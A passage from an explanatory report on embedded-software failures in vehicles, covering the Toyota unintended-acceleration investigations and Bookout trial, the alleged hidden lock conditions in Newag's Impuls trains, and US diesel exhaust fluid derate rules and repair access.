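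If the short occurred during driving, the car entered limp mode. After the driver switched the ignition off and on, pressing the accelerator quickly still produced limp mode, but pressing it slowly could make the throttle jump and even open fully. Pressing the brake then no longer closed the throttle, but releasing the accelerator always did. Three accelerator pedals that had not failed also contained whiskers.

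For a car to accelerate with nobody touching the pedal, there would have to be a second fault. Both faults would have to connect the right wires with the right resistance, and in most versions they would have to occur within half a second of each other. NASA estimated that about 7% of the possible pairs of pedal voltages would open the throttle wide without storing a fault code, while 86% would store one. If faults produced voltages at random, there would be about 12 codes for every undetected wide opening. NASA counted 540 complaints that might have had an electronic cause. At that ratio, they would imply more than 6,000 codes, but the warranty records contained 348 relevant ones.

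The comparison is good evidence against double electrical faults as the main cause of the complaints, although NASA did not treat it as proof and real faults don't produce voltages at random. It does not rule out, or even make less likely, a software failure that also prevents the car from storing codes.

### The wording of the conclusion

NASA reported that, with the tools it used, "software defects that unilaterally cause a UA were not found" ("UA" is unintended acceleration). It also wrote that the absence of proof that the system as a whole had caused unintended acceleration "does not mean it could not occur". Its testing and analysis did not find that Toyota's electronics "are a likely cause of large throttle openings" of the kind drivers described.

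Ray LaHood, then US Secretary of Transportation, went much further in public, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period" (quoted in Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert*, 2013). Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm critical of NHTSA, objected that the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how the conclusions were reached.

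### How one task could disable the pedal

Barr and three colleagues had access to Toyota's code for about 18 months. He presented their findings to an Oklahoma jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* in 2013, and his slides survive as *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*.

The Camry's main processor runs 24 tasks, which are small programs that take turns using it. The operating system keeps a list with one bit for each task, showing whether that task should run. If a task's bit changes from 1 to 0, the operating system stops scheduling that task, which Barr called "task death". Restarting the car brings the task back.

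The court kept the name of the most important task secret, so it was called "Task X" at trial. Task X reads the accelerator pedal and calculates the throttle command, a number that a separate motor-control task uses to position the valve. If Task X stops running, the motor-control task keeps using the last command. If that command was 20%, the throttle stays 20% open when the driver releases the pedal. A second corruption could change the stored command to 50%, and the motor would then open the valve further.

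According to Barr, Task X also contained all five fail-safe modes and was needed to store most fault codes. If it stopped running, the driver would therefore lose control of the throttle and most of the protection against that loss, and a mechanic would not find the usual evidence. Barr argued that Toyota should have put the throttle calculation and its fail-safes in separate parts of the system, so that one fault could not disable both.

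Barr also found that NASA had worked from wrong or incomplete information about several protections.

| Protection | What NASA understood | What Barr found |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory in the main processor | Present | Absent |
| Second copies of critical data | Kept for throttle-control variables | Missing for the throttle command and the operating system's task data |
| Largest share of the stack in use | 41%, according to Toyota | 94%, not counting recursion |
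| What restarts the watchdog | The lowest-priority task | A regular timer interrupt |
| The monitor's source code | Not supplied to NASA | Reviewed by Barr's team |

A single-event upset or a software mistake that writes data to the wrong place could flip a bit in unprotected memory. Barr concentrated on the stack, the memory in which a processor keeps track of functions it has started but not finished. The stack grows with each function call and shrinks with each return. If it outgrows its space, it overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which in the Camry included operating-system data.

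Toyota calculated that about 2,400 of the stack's 4,096 bytes would always be free. Barr put the figure at only about 250, because Toyota had left out some 350 functions and the memory that the operating system uses when it switches tasks. The code also used recursion, in which a function calls itself, and this makes the maximum memory use hard to determine in advance. Barr concluded that the stack could overflow. His figures show a dangerously small margin, but his slides do not report an overflow in a running car.

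The watchdog would not have caught a dead task either. Unlike a jammed task, a dead one uses no processor time, so the rest of the software runs normally and keeps restarting the timer. That would be true whether NASA or Barr was right about which part of the software restarts the timer. A better design would have each task report that it had run, and would restart the timer only after all of them had reported. Barr noted that the 2005 Prius had a better watchdog.

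Barr also criticised the general quality of the code. It had more than 11,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can change, and 67 functions that he considered too complex to test. NASA had counted over 7,000 violations of some of the rules in MISRA-C, a widely used set of coding guidelines for cars. Barr checked the full set and counted more than 80,000. Such figures are a reason to suspect that the code contained undiscovered mistakes, but not proof that any of them opened a throttle.

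### The vehicle tests

Engineers working with Barr disabled tasks in real Camrys to find out what would happen when a task died. Only one of the 24 task deaths led to a watchdog reset. Fifteen went undetected in at least one test. In one run with Task X dead and the cruise control set to 68 mph, the car passed 90 mph and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

One check on the monitor could detect that Task X had died, but only when the driver's use of the brake changed. If the driver pressed the brake after the task died, the monitor would detect that the main processor had not responded. About a fifth of a second later it would force the throttle to idle, and about three seconds after that it would stall the engine. If the driver was already touching the brake when the task died, the check did nothing until the driver's foot came completely off the pedal, which few drivers in a runaway car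 would think to do. In a test of this second case at about 45 mph, the throttle stayed open for more than 30 seconds.

These tests are strong evidence of what happens when a task dies, but not of how often tasks die on the road, because the engineers caused each death themselves. The tests also covered few of the possible cases. Each of the 24 tasks can be alive or dead, which gives 2<sup>24</sup>, or more than 16 million, combinations, before allowing for the car's speed or the driver's reactions.

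### The crash and the verdict

In September 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The car left about 150 feet of skid marks, which Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, took as a sign that the throttle was open during braking. Barr also cited another expert's opinion that the car would have stopped in a shorter distance with the throttle closed, testimony that the driver was alert and braking, and inspections that found no trapped pedal or mechanical fault. He told the jury that the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause, but that he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty.

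Toyota blamed driver error. One of its engineers had accepted in pre-trial testimony that all car software has bugs, and said the issue was whether a bug was "an important material bug". Toyota's software expert argued that the throttle system had several layers of protection, including the monitor's brake check. Barr replied that a designed fail-safe would not wait for the driver to act, let alone require the driver to release the brake. Bronstad (2013) reported in *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* that Toyota had asked the court in a separate federal case to strike out Barr's evidence.

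The Oklahoma jury found against Toyota in October 2013 and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled before the jury decided on them. A lawyer for the plaintiffs, discussing the skid marks, told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that Toyota "just couldn't explain those away".

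The skid marks are good evidence that Bookout braked, but they don't show what held the throttle open, because a driver can press both pedals at once. Barr's explanation also depends on the coincidence that she was already braking when Task X died, and on her never fully releasing the pedal afterward. If she had first braked after the task died, the monitor should have closed the throttle almost at once. Yet Barr also thought she had pumped the brakes, which would have used up the vacuum that assists them. He said that many drivers who pump the brakes don't fully release the pedal. That is possible, but nothing recorded whether Bookout fully released hers.

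Barr's criticism of the design is more convincing than his account of the crash. A car should not depend on one unprotected bit for both throttle control and its fail-safes, whatever caused Bookout's accident. The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not, so its verdict did not establish that a task had died.

### Floor mats, sticking pedals and the wrong pedal

The best physical evidence was for floor mats that trapped the accelerator. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes a fatal crash near San Diego in August 2009, in a Lexus lent by a dealer. After the fire, investigators found the accelerator pedal melted onto a floor mat from a larger model, in a position known to hold the throttle open. Another customer had borrowed the same car three days earlier and had the same problem, but freed the pedal.

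Some pedals also stuck because of friction inside the assembly. Toyota found this defect and demonstrated it to NHTSA. But it usually affected cars at lower power, and NHTSA had identified only one complaint that it believed involved a sticking pedal.

NHTSA thought pedal error explained many of the other complaints. Most described a car that was stationary or moving very slowly, then accelerated hard while the brakes seemed not to work. NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable the brakes, so an electronic explanation would often need two separate failures. A driver who pressed the accelerator instead of the brake would experience both symptoms. When NHTSA inspected crashed cars in 2010, their event data recorders indicated that drivers had been pressing the accelerator and had braked only in the last second or so, if at all, except in one case where the pedal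 was trapped.

When a car sped along a motorway for several minutes, NHTSA mainly blamed floor mats, not pedal error, which is a poor explanation for such long events. It also confirmed that brakes could overcome a fully open throttle, but repeated pumping could weaken them. This helps explain how a driver with a trapped pedal could brake hard and still fail to stop.

The number of complaints was little help in choosing between these explanations. NASA found no general increase when Toyota introduced electronic throttles, but complaints rose after publicity. The publicity may have led drivers to report real events they would otherwise have ignored, or to reinterpret old ones.

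### Why the evidence could not settle it

A mechanic could find no fault code and have a normal test drive whether the driver had pressed the wrong pedal or Task X had died. If the driver pressed the wrong pedal, there would be no code because nothing had failed. If Task X died, the software that should have stored the code was no longer running, and restarting the engine would remove the fault.

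The engineers best placed to check Barr's work could not freely read the code. Toyota agreed in 2011 to reveal it for the lawsuits (*Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases*, Los Angeles Times, 2011), and Barr's team read it in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements. Other engineers could judge his reasoning from the slides and testimony, but they could not repeat his stack calculation or look for any protection he might have missed.

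Event data recorders in cars were less helpful than flight recorders. A car's recorder is usually part of the airbag computer and saves a few seconds of data when it detects a crash. Toyota's recorders of that period kept about five seconds from before the crash. They took one sample a second, during which a car at 60 mph travels 88 feet, so they could miss a brief press of either pedal.

The accelerator reading also reached the recorder from the engine computer. If Task X had died, the recorder might have saved an old pedal value, and investigators would have read it as the driver's action. But a frozen value can't explain a recording in which the pedal reading rises steadily before impact, and it doesn't by itself explain why so many recordings showed no braking. The recordings supported pedal error as an explanation across a group of crashes, but in some cars they could not rule out a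 software failure.

### Recalls, settlements and a criminal penalty

Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles in the United States for trapped or sticking pedals. It replaced or reshaped pedals, and on some models added a brake override, which returns the engine to idle if the driver presses both pedals. It also agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle claims by owners who said the controversy had reduced the value of their cars. After the Bookout verdict, it began negotiating settlements in hundreds of injury and death cases.

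Toyota's largest single penalty was for misleading consumers about mechanical problems, not software. In March 2014 it agreed to pay the US government $1.2 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspended one criminal count of wire fraud while the company met set conditions. Toyota admitted that in 2009 and 2010 it had misled US consumers about floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick. It had assured the public that it had dealt with the root cause when it knew that other models had a similar floor-mat problem, and it had concealed the sticking pedals. The agreement included no finding that the electronic throttle was defective, so it doesn't confirm Barr's theory.

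### Recorder rules and ISO 26262

US law still does not require every car to have an event data recorder, but since September 2012 any recorder fitted to a new light vehicle has had to meet common rules. It must save the speed, the throttle or accelerator position and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to ten times a second for 20 seconds. The rule originally required most manufacturers to comply by September 2027, so cars built in 2026 may still keep the shorter record. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

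A longer record with more frequent samples would make it much easier to see a driver move from one pedal to the other, but the pedal reading would still come from the computer under suspicion. Solving that problem would take a separate connection from the pedal sensor to the recorder, or a record of whether each software task was running.

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, deals more directly with the weaknesses Barr described. It first appeared in November 2011, years after Toyota had designed the 2005 Camry. Engineers following the standard begin by listing hazards, such as acceleration the driver did not request. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in situations where that could happen, and how easily the driver could control it. The ratings determine a grade from A to D, and D has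 the strictest requirements.

At grade D, the hardware must prevent or control at least 99% of the random faults that could cause the hazard on their own, weighted by how often they occur. A design with unprotected memory for the throttle command would need another way to reach that figure. If software of different grades shares a processor, engineers must show that a fault in one part can't corrupt another part's memory or use up its processing time. They must also plan how the system will detect faults and reach a safe state, and that planning would expose a watchdog that misses dead tasks.

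The 2018 edition extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles and added guidance on computer chips. US law does not require carmakers to follow it, but many do and expect their suppliers to do the same. The standard also does not require a car to keep a trace of its software for investigators. A carmaker could follow it and greatly reduce the chance of an undetected task death, yet have no record to check when a driver reports one.

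## Polish trains that would not start after servicing

The Polish train manufacturer Newag is accused of writing software to disable its own trains. The experts in the Bookout case made no such claim about Toyota, whose critics accused it of careless engineering. In 2022 several of Newag's Impuls electric trains would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. Security researchers who read the software in the trains' controllers reported that it contained hidden conditions for stopping a train, including a long stay at a competitor's workshop. Newag denies adding these conditions.

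### Ready to run, with no voltage at the motors

Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in south-west Poland, had eleven Impuls trains that needed a major service after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the work with a bid of about $5.5 million, some $750,000 less than Newag's. These figures come from BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), a summary of a conference talk by the researchers.

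SPS took the first train apart, sent components to their manufacturers for checks, and reassembled everything according to Newag's 20,000-page maintenance manual. In spring 2022 the computer reported that the train was ready to run, but when commanded to start, the train only released its brakes. The inverters, which supply the motors with current, gave them no voltage. According to the trade publication Rollingstock World, there was no error code.

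A second train also would not start after its service. SPS then coupled a working Impuls to one of the stopped trains to tow it, and the working train stopped too. As of December 2023, the researchers had not explained why.

The trains had run before the service but would not run after it, so the obvious suspicion was that SPS had reassembled something wrongly. Its mechanics searched the manual and found no answer. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual did not mention one.

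With its six longest trains out of service, the operator cut its timetable, and passengers crowded into shorter trains. Each day of delay cost SPS more than $1,000 in contractual penalties. Rollingstock World reports that SPS faced a penalty of more than 2 million złoty, or about €0.5 million.

Accounts differ on whether Newag tried to help. BadCyber reports that it refused. Newag's white paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), describes the company asking SPS for records and then for the train, to examine at its works in Nowy Sącz. SPS wanted Newag's technicians to come to the workshop instead, because it had applied for a court expert to inspect the trains as evidence.

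### Finding the flags

SPS found the security group Dragon Sector by searching the web for "Polish hackers". Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz took the job. They had a stopped train, two spare controllers and the controller manufacturer's development software, but no documentation of the controller.

The researchers first monitored the messages between the train's computers but could not easily interpret them. The development software could load a program into a controller but could not read one out. When they loaded an older version of the program into a spare controller, the controller stopped responding. Eventually they found a debugging interface and copied the memory through it, one byte at a time. Few good tools existed for translating this processor's machine code into readable form, so they extended one called Ghidra.

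rysiek's *Newag admits* (2024) explains that the controller has three kinds of memory. Flash memory holds the program, NVRAM holds settings and other data that must survive a loss of power, and working memory loses its contents at power-off. The values that kept the trains from moving were in NVRAM, so switching a train off and on again did not help. Unlike the Qantas air-data unit, the trains therefore kept the evidence until someone could read it.

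The researchers copied the memory of several controllers, some from working trains and some from stopped ones, and looked for values that differed. An invented example with three flags shows how this comparison works.

| Flag | Working train 1 | Working train 2 | Stopped train 1 | Stopped train 2 | Could it be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No; a train runs with A set |
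| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not of both stoppages |

The method can be used without knowing what a flag means, but it assumes that the trains are otherwise alike and stopped for the same reason. Almost every train had a different software version and set of functions, so many differences had nothing to do with the stoppage. A flag that always differs may also be a result of the stoppage rather than its cause.

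The researchers could distinguish between the two with a desk test. A controller removed from its train runs for a while before it detects that the rest of the train is missing, and until then it indicates whether it is ready to run the inverters. They could therefore change a value and see the effect without a train.

After about six weeks, the operator was preparing to cancel SPS's contract and give the work to Newag. With less than a day left, the researchers found a combination of flags that seemed to work. Then a capacitor burned out in their last working controller, and they repaired it with parts from the other controller. They finished configuring it at 2 a.m., and one of them took it to the workshop by train. The Impuls did not start because they had forgotten one flag. They corrected it, and the train started at 8:42. The operator's delegation arrived at 9:30, and SPS kept the contract.

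### What the code contained

The working flags got the train moving but did not show who or what had set the wrong ones. Over the following months the researchers read the programs from dozens of trains. They reported that the programs contained several conditions for stopping a train, which varied from train to train.

| Condition in the code | Result |
|---|---|
| The train has spent at least ten days at one of certain workshops | It will not run |
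| A component's serial number has changed | It will not run |
| The train has covered a million kilometres | It "breaks down" |
| The date passes a three-part test | It reports a compressor fault and does not raise its pantographs, the arms that collect current from the overhead line |

To check the workshop condition, the code compared the train's satellite position with rectangles defined by latitude and longitude. One rectangle ran from 53.13845 to 53.13882 degrees north and from 17.99011 to 17.99837 degrees east. This strip, about 40 metres wide and 550 metres long, is next to the main station in Bydgoszcz, where Newag's competitor PESA has a site.

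A train in ordinary service would have little reason to spend ten days inside such a strip, so the condition would stay hidden for years. A major service would easily trigger it, since SPS's contract allowed 60 working days for each train. Mechanics would then find, as SPS did, that a train that had arrived in working order would not start.

Another rectangle covered Newag's own factory, but it applied only if a separate test flag was on. BadCyber presumes this was for testing. The flag is also a clue to who wrote the code, because an outsider would have little reason to add a test switch for Newag's site.

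The compressor fault appeared on 21 November 2022 in a train that was not in a workshop. Mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. The code checked the day, month and year separately, and reported a fault only if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021.

| Date | Day ≥ 21? | Month ≥ 11? | Year ≥ 2021? | Fault reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the train was already out of service |
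| 10 January 2022 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 20 November 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 21 November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| 1 December 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 21 December 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| 1 January 2023 | No | No | Yes | No |

The operator had planned to send this train for servicing in November 2021, but it went in earlier and returned to service in January 2022, when the day and month tests were both false. If the programmer meant "on or after 21 November 2021", the test was wrong. A correct test would compare whole dates, for instance by writing each as one number, so that 10 January 2022 becomes 20220110, which is greater than 20211121. With that test, the train would have failed as soon as it returned. The separate tests instead produced a fault that lasts from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December every year. According to rysiek, train 31WE-015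 does stop and recover on these dates.

If the researchers are right, the program reported a compressor fault that it had not detected, which could easily mislead a careful mechanic. Someone who replaced the compressor on 30 November would find the train working the next morning and reasonably record a successful repair, but the fault report would return three weeks later.

BadCyber also describes a way to release a stopped train by pressing a sequence of buttons in the cab and on the computer's screen. After the media reported that SPS had restarted an Impuls, a software update removed this option from the trains. One train carried an undocumented device with a mobile-phone modem, and the computer sent the status of the lock to this device. Nothing stopped working when the researchers removed the device.

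The researchers examined 29 trains and found that 24 had functions not mentioned in the official instructions. According to Rollingstock World, the trains' owners included ten operators. Newag had built more than 200 Impuls trains, and these 29 came to the researchers' attention partly because some had broken down, so the proportion of the whole fleet with such functions could be much lower.

### Newag's denial and the evidence against it

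Newag called the accusation "slander from our competition" in a statement quoted by Railway Technology, and suggested that a competitor might have interfered with the software. In the white paper, it argues that it had no motive because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business, while its sales of new trains depend on a reputation for reliability. It also says that a major service requires other technical documents and access to software as well as a manual, and that SPS took the job without checking that it had them.

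That last argument is a fair criticism of how the operator and SPS prepared, but it doesn't explain why the software would count days at a competitor's address. Newag had bid for this contract, which weakens the argument about motive. Rollingstock World also reports that the operator sent trains back to Newag, which restored them for an additional payment.

Several facts make outside interference unlikely. According to Newag's own chronology, the operator asked for help with a stopped train in April 2022, before SPS hired Dragon Sector, so Dragon Sector can't have caused the first stoppages. The chronology also lists faults in two trains that the operator had not yet sent for servicing, so SPS's work on those trains can't have caused those faults. The stop conditions were found in trains belonging to different operators. A manager at one operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary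 meeting that the company had 23 types of vehicle and had seen the problem only in these trains.

Newag says the researchers knew they were infringing its rights because the train's display showed a copyright warning. As far as rysiek could establish, the warning appeared when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, and one version of the lock used the same 21-day limit. The display and the controller run separate software. If an outsider had added the lock, it would be odd for Newag's display to use the same interval to detect tampering. When asked what triggers the warning, Newag's spokesperson said the company did not know because "we are not the authors".

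The researchers know the code best, but they were working for SPS, which had money at stake. However, CERT Polska, the national computer-security response team, found their conclusions trustworthy, according to rysiek. Newag says that the source code it holds contains no locking function. An investigator could test this by compiling the archived source for each software version and comparing the result with the program in the trains. If the two matched, either those versions had no lock or Newag's source contained it. If they differed, the comparison would at least identify the altered part.

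### Was the repair safe?

Newag wants every train the researchers worked on taken out of service until the software's rights holder has checked it. It warns that unauthorised changes to the control system could disable safety functions. Dragon Sector replies that it changed no program code and that all the trains still run Newag's original software.

Both sides can be right about what happened, because "the control system" includes the settings as well as the program. The researchers changed values in NVRAM and left flash memory alone. A modified program would have needed new certification before the train could carry passengers. For that reason they did not fix 31WE-015, whose fault depends on the date and not on a stored value. (BadCyber, writing earlier, reported that their tool had repaired every affected train.)

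Changing settings can be dangerous too, particularly without documentation, so Newag had some reason to request a check. But the researchers' restraint limited the risk, and a train that may stop because of a hidden condition also needs an inspection. Newag recommends sealing the important service and diagnostic connectors. This would make sabotage harder, but it could also block the kind of access Dragon Sector used to read the memory.

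### The law on decompiling to correct an error

Decompiling a program means turning its machine code back into a form that people can read. This involves copying and translating the program, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. In case C-13/20, *Top System*, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2021 that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program without permission to correct errors that affect its operation, including by disabling a function that interferes with it. The purchaser may decompile only as far as the correction requires, and a contract can regulate how the purchaser exercises this right.

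Newag argues that the ruling doesn't protect SPS or Dragon Sector. One of its reasons is that the operator never bought a licence for the controller software, so neither the operator nor the two firms lawfully held it. Yet the operator bought trains that cannot run without that software. A court would have to decide whether buying the trains made the operator a lawful holder of the software, and whether the owner's right covers a workshop and the specialists it hires.

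In its lawsuit, which rysiek quotes, Newag also argues that the researchers changed a parameter, so they neither found nor corrected an error, and decompiling was unnecessary. The company accepts that they installed no modified software, which undermines its earlier suggestion that they had altered the program and sent the trains "crazy".

The flags alone did not show what had set them, so finding the cause meant reading the decompiled program. As rysiek puts it, a car may need only one small screw tightened, but the mechanic has to understand the engine to know which one. The claim that decompiling was unnecessary has some support, since comparing stored values helped to identify the flags. But an engineer who reset them without reading the program could return a train to service and see it stop again after its next long stay in a workshop.

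It is harder to say whether a deliberately written function can be an "error", but the ruling's reference to disabling a function helps the researchers' case. Newag can hardly defend the lock as a legitimate feature while denying that it exists.

### The lawsuits and inquiries

Newag sued SPS and the researchers in the Warsaw District Court, alleging defamation and copyright infringement, as Krechetov and Savenkova reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (2024). At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, it was seeking almost 6 million złoty, or about €1.4 million. The judge refused Newag's request to hear the case in private. A lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Polish civil-society organisation, told rysiek that the suit might be a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to discourage public criticism.

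Newag has both made criminal complaints and been the subject of them. In June 2022 it complained to prosecutors, claiming that someone had altered the distance reading in a train's recorder, and the case moved to Bydgoszcz and then Inowrocław. In April 2023 it also alerted Poland's internal security and military counter-intelligence services to interference with the control system. The internal security agency referred the matter to prosecutors in Nowy Sącz that October. By December, prosecutors in Kraków were investigating the allegations about the locks. In March 2024 the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began auditing a 2016 contract for 17 Newag trains in West Pomerania. The audit, described in the bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, was to include "possible technical solutions" that Newag had applied.

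SPS had complained to the competition authority, UOKiK, in July 2022. According to Newag, UOKiK declined to open proceedings because it considered the matter a civil dispute. After the researchers' findings became public, UOKiK opened a case on 7 December 2023 at the request of the political party Razem.

None of these steps established who wrote the stop conditions. Newag's accounts for 2025, signed on 24 April (Newag, 2026), don't clarify the status of the Warsaw case. Their note on court cases covers only land disputes, and the three lawsuits reported as decided in 2025 concern other companies. The Warsaw case's absence from those decisions is only weak evidence that it is unresolved, because the note doesn't list it as pending either. Newag has prospered despite the affair, with pre-tax profit rising from 150 million złoty in 2024 to 432 million in 2025.

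Newag and its critics agree that operators should secure what they need for repairs when they buy trains. Newag's white paper says that rail law, unlike the rules for cars, gives outside workshops no guaranteed right to repair, so operators have to obtain documents, software and licences. The critic rysiek wants public buyers to demand documentation, source code and a licence that lets contractors modify it. Documentation alone would not have helped SPS, because a hidden function is by definition undocumented. The buyer would also need a way to confirm that the source code it received is the code running in the train.

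## Tractors and trucks that cut their own power: fault codes, repair tools and the law

The stop conditions that researchers found in the Polish trains were missing from the manual, and Newag denies writing them. Diesel trucks and tractors also carry software that can bring them nearly to a standstill, but their makers describe it openly, and in the United States the government has required it. The controller cuts speed or power when it detects a problem with the exhaust treatment, even if the engine could still run at full power. If the exhaust fluid tank is empty, the driver can refill it. A failed sensor is harder to deal with because the tools for finding the fault may belong to the dealer.

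### What the fluid does

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and help form smog. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits these emissions. According to EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid*, nearly all diesel road trucks since 2010, and many tractors and construction machines, have used selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to meet the limits.

An SCR system has its own tank of diesel exhaust fluid, which is about one-third urea and two-thirds water. A valve sprays the fluid into the hot exhaust, where the urea breaks down into ammonia. Inside a catalyst, the ammonia reacts with the nitrogen oxides to form nitrogen and water. For nitric oxide, the reaction is:

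4NO + 4NH<sub>3</sub> + O<sub>2</sub> → 4N<sub>2</sub> + 6H<sub>2</sub>O

The controller has to spray the right amount of fluid, since too little leaves NOx in the exhaust and too much lets ammonia escape. It uses sensors for the fluid's level, temperature and quality, and NOx sensors before and after the catalyst. If 500 parts per million of NOx go in and 25 come out, the system is removing 95% of it.

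Without diesel exhaust fluid, the engine still pulls as well as before, so the driver saves the cost of the fluid and notices no difference. But NOx emissions rise by as much as 100 times, according to *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which the Natural Resources Defense Council filed with seven other environmental groups. Regulators therefore wanted a penalty that the driver would notice, which EPA calls an "inducement" and drivers call a derate.

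### Seventeen days to 25 mph

For trucks from model year 2027, the US rule *Inducements related to SCR* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a speed limit that falls as the truck accumulates driving hours after the controller detects a problem. Time spent idling doesn't count. If the wire to the fluid-quality sensor breaks on a long-distance truck that drives ten hours a day, each day after the controller detects the problem adds ten hours to the count.

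| Hours since detection | Top speed | Day | Time to drive 500 miles at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 mph | 1 | 7.7 hours |
| 6 | 60 mph | 1 | 8.3 hours |
| 12 | 55 mph | 2 | 9.1 hours |
| 20 | 50 mph | 3 | 10 hours |
| 86 | 45 mph | 9 | 11.1 hours |
| 119 | 40 mph | 12 | 12.5 hours |
| 144 | 35 mph | 15 | 14.3 hours |
| 164 | 25 mph | 17 | 20 hours |

US law generally lets a truck driver drive for 11 hours in a shift, so from the ninth day a driver can no longer finish a 500-mile run in one shift. At each step, the truck's top speed falls by 1 mph every five minutes, so the last step, from 35 to 25 mph, takes 50 minutes. Slower vehicles get less time. A truck that has averaged less than 15 mph, as a refuse truck might, starts with a limit of 45 mph and is down to 25 mph after 30 hours.

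Limits on older machines could be much stricter. EPA describes derates to as little as 5 mph, and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives four hours as the earlier limit for farm equipment before the machine dropped to idle. A combine harvester that detected a fault in the morning could be unable to work by midday, possibly during the only dry week of the harvest.

In August 2025, EPA told manufacturers that they could reprogram existing machines with more lenient power limits. Under EPA's *Revised Guidance for Light Duty Vehicles, Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2025), a heavy truck can keep full power for the first 650 miles or 10 hours. It then loses 15% of its torque, loses 30% after 4,200 miles or 80 hours, and is limited to 25 mph after 8,400 miles or 160 hours. A tractor loses a quarter of its torque after 36 hours. After 100 hours, the maker can restrict it to idling, stop it from restarting, or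 let it keep working with half its torque. The maker can also give the operator a button that restores full power for 30 minutes, up to three times per incident, which is enough to get a tractor off a road.

### An empty tank and a broken wire

Four kinds of problem start the countdown in the 2027 rule: a nearly empty tank, fluid of the wrong concentration, a missing catalyst, and an open circuit in any of nine listed parts. The schedule is the same for all four.

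| What happened | What the controller detects | Does NOx rise? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver let the tank run down | Level at 2.5%, or three hours' supply | Yes, once the fluid runs out |
| Somebody filled the tank with water | Concentration too low | Yes |
| Somebody removed the catalyst | Catalyst missing | Yes |
| The quality sensor misreads good fluid | Concentration too low | No |
| The wire to the tank's temperature sensor broke | Open circuit | Not necessarily |

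Broken wires are included because the controller cannot distinguish them from an unplugged sensor. If an open circuit had no consequences, an owner could avoid buying fluid by unplugging a sensor. But this also penalizes the many honest owners whose sensors fail. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, calls derates with a full tank a common complaint among hauliers. EPA says a sensor error in 2021 caused failures across all brands and led to an industry-wide recall.

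The 2025 guidance for tractors and other off-road machines allows the controller to treat the fluid as poor and start the countdown if its fluid assessment is "indeterminate" for eight operating hours in a row.

In March 2026, EPA told manufacturers that they could drop the quality sensor and use the NOx sensors to judge the fluid by its effect. This should reduce false alarms, because a faulty quality sensor can no longer report good fluid as bad, but it does not make diagnosis easier. If the NOx sensors show that the system is removing 60% of the NOx instead of 95%, the fluid may be weak, but the spray valve may also be clogged, the catalyst worn out or one of the NOx sensors wrong. A mechanic needs further tests to find the cause.

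### What a code reader can do

Trucks and many tractors use a common format for fault codes, with one number for the part or quantity and another for how it failed. For example, 1761 stands for the level of diesel exhaust fluid in the tank. If the second number is 1, the reading is valid and far too low, so the tank needs filling. A 5 means an open circuit, so the mechanic should look for a broken wire or a loose plug. A generic code reader can show both numbers, which may be all a mechanic needs for a simple fault.

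Other jobs need more than the code.

| Job | Generic code reader | Maker's full software |
|---|---|---|
| Read standard emissions codes and live sensor readings | Yes | Yes |
| Read the maker's own codes, with the test steps for each | In part | Yes |
| Run a test on command, such as spraying a measured dose of fluid | Seldom | Yes |
| Set up a new controller or sensor to work with the machine | Seldom | Yes |
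| Clear a derate | Yes, under the 2027 truck rule; it varies on older machines | Yes |

(Some independent companies sell tools that fall between the two columns, using information they get from the makers.)

Setting up a new part is often called parts pairing. A replacement controller may arrive without the settings for that machine, or the other controllers may not respond to it until somebody registers its serial number. There can be good reasons for this, since a sensor may need calibration and an engine controller with another model's settings could do damage. But a farmer who has correctly diagnosed the fault and installed the right part may still have to wait for a dealer to set it up with a laptop.

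The rules are written to stop owners from clearing codes instead of fixing faults. On a 2027 truck, a fault that returns within 40 hours counts as the same fault, and the countdown resumes where it stopped. The 2025 guidance has a similar 36-hour rule for tractors. Suppose a mechanic clears the code on a tractor 90 hours into a 100-hour countdown. If the fault returns the next day, the tractor has 10 hours left, but if it doesn't return for 37 operating hours, the count can start again from zero. An intermittent fault in a connector could therefore go on for months without reaching the final stage, or reach it in the middle of a job, depending on how often the connector loses contact.

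### What the lost time costs

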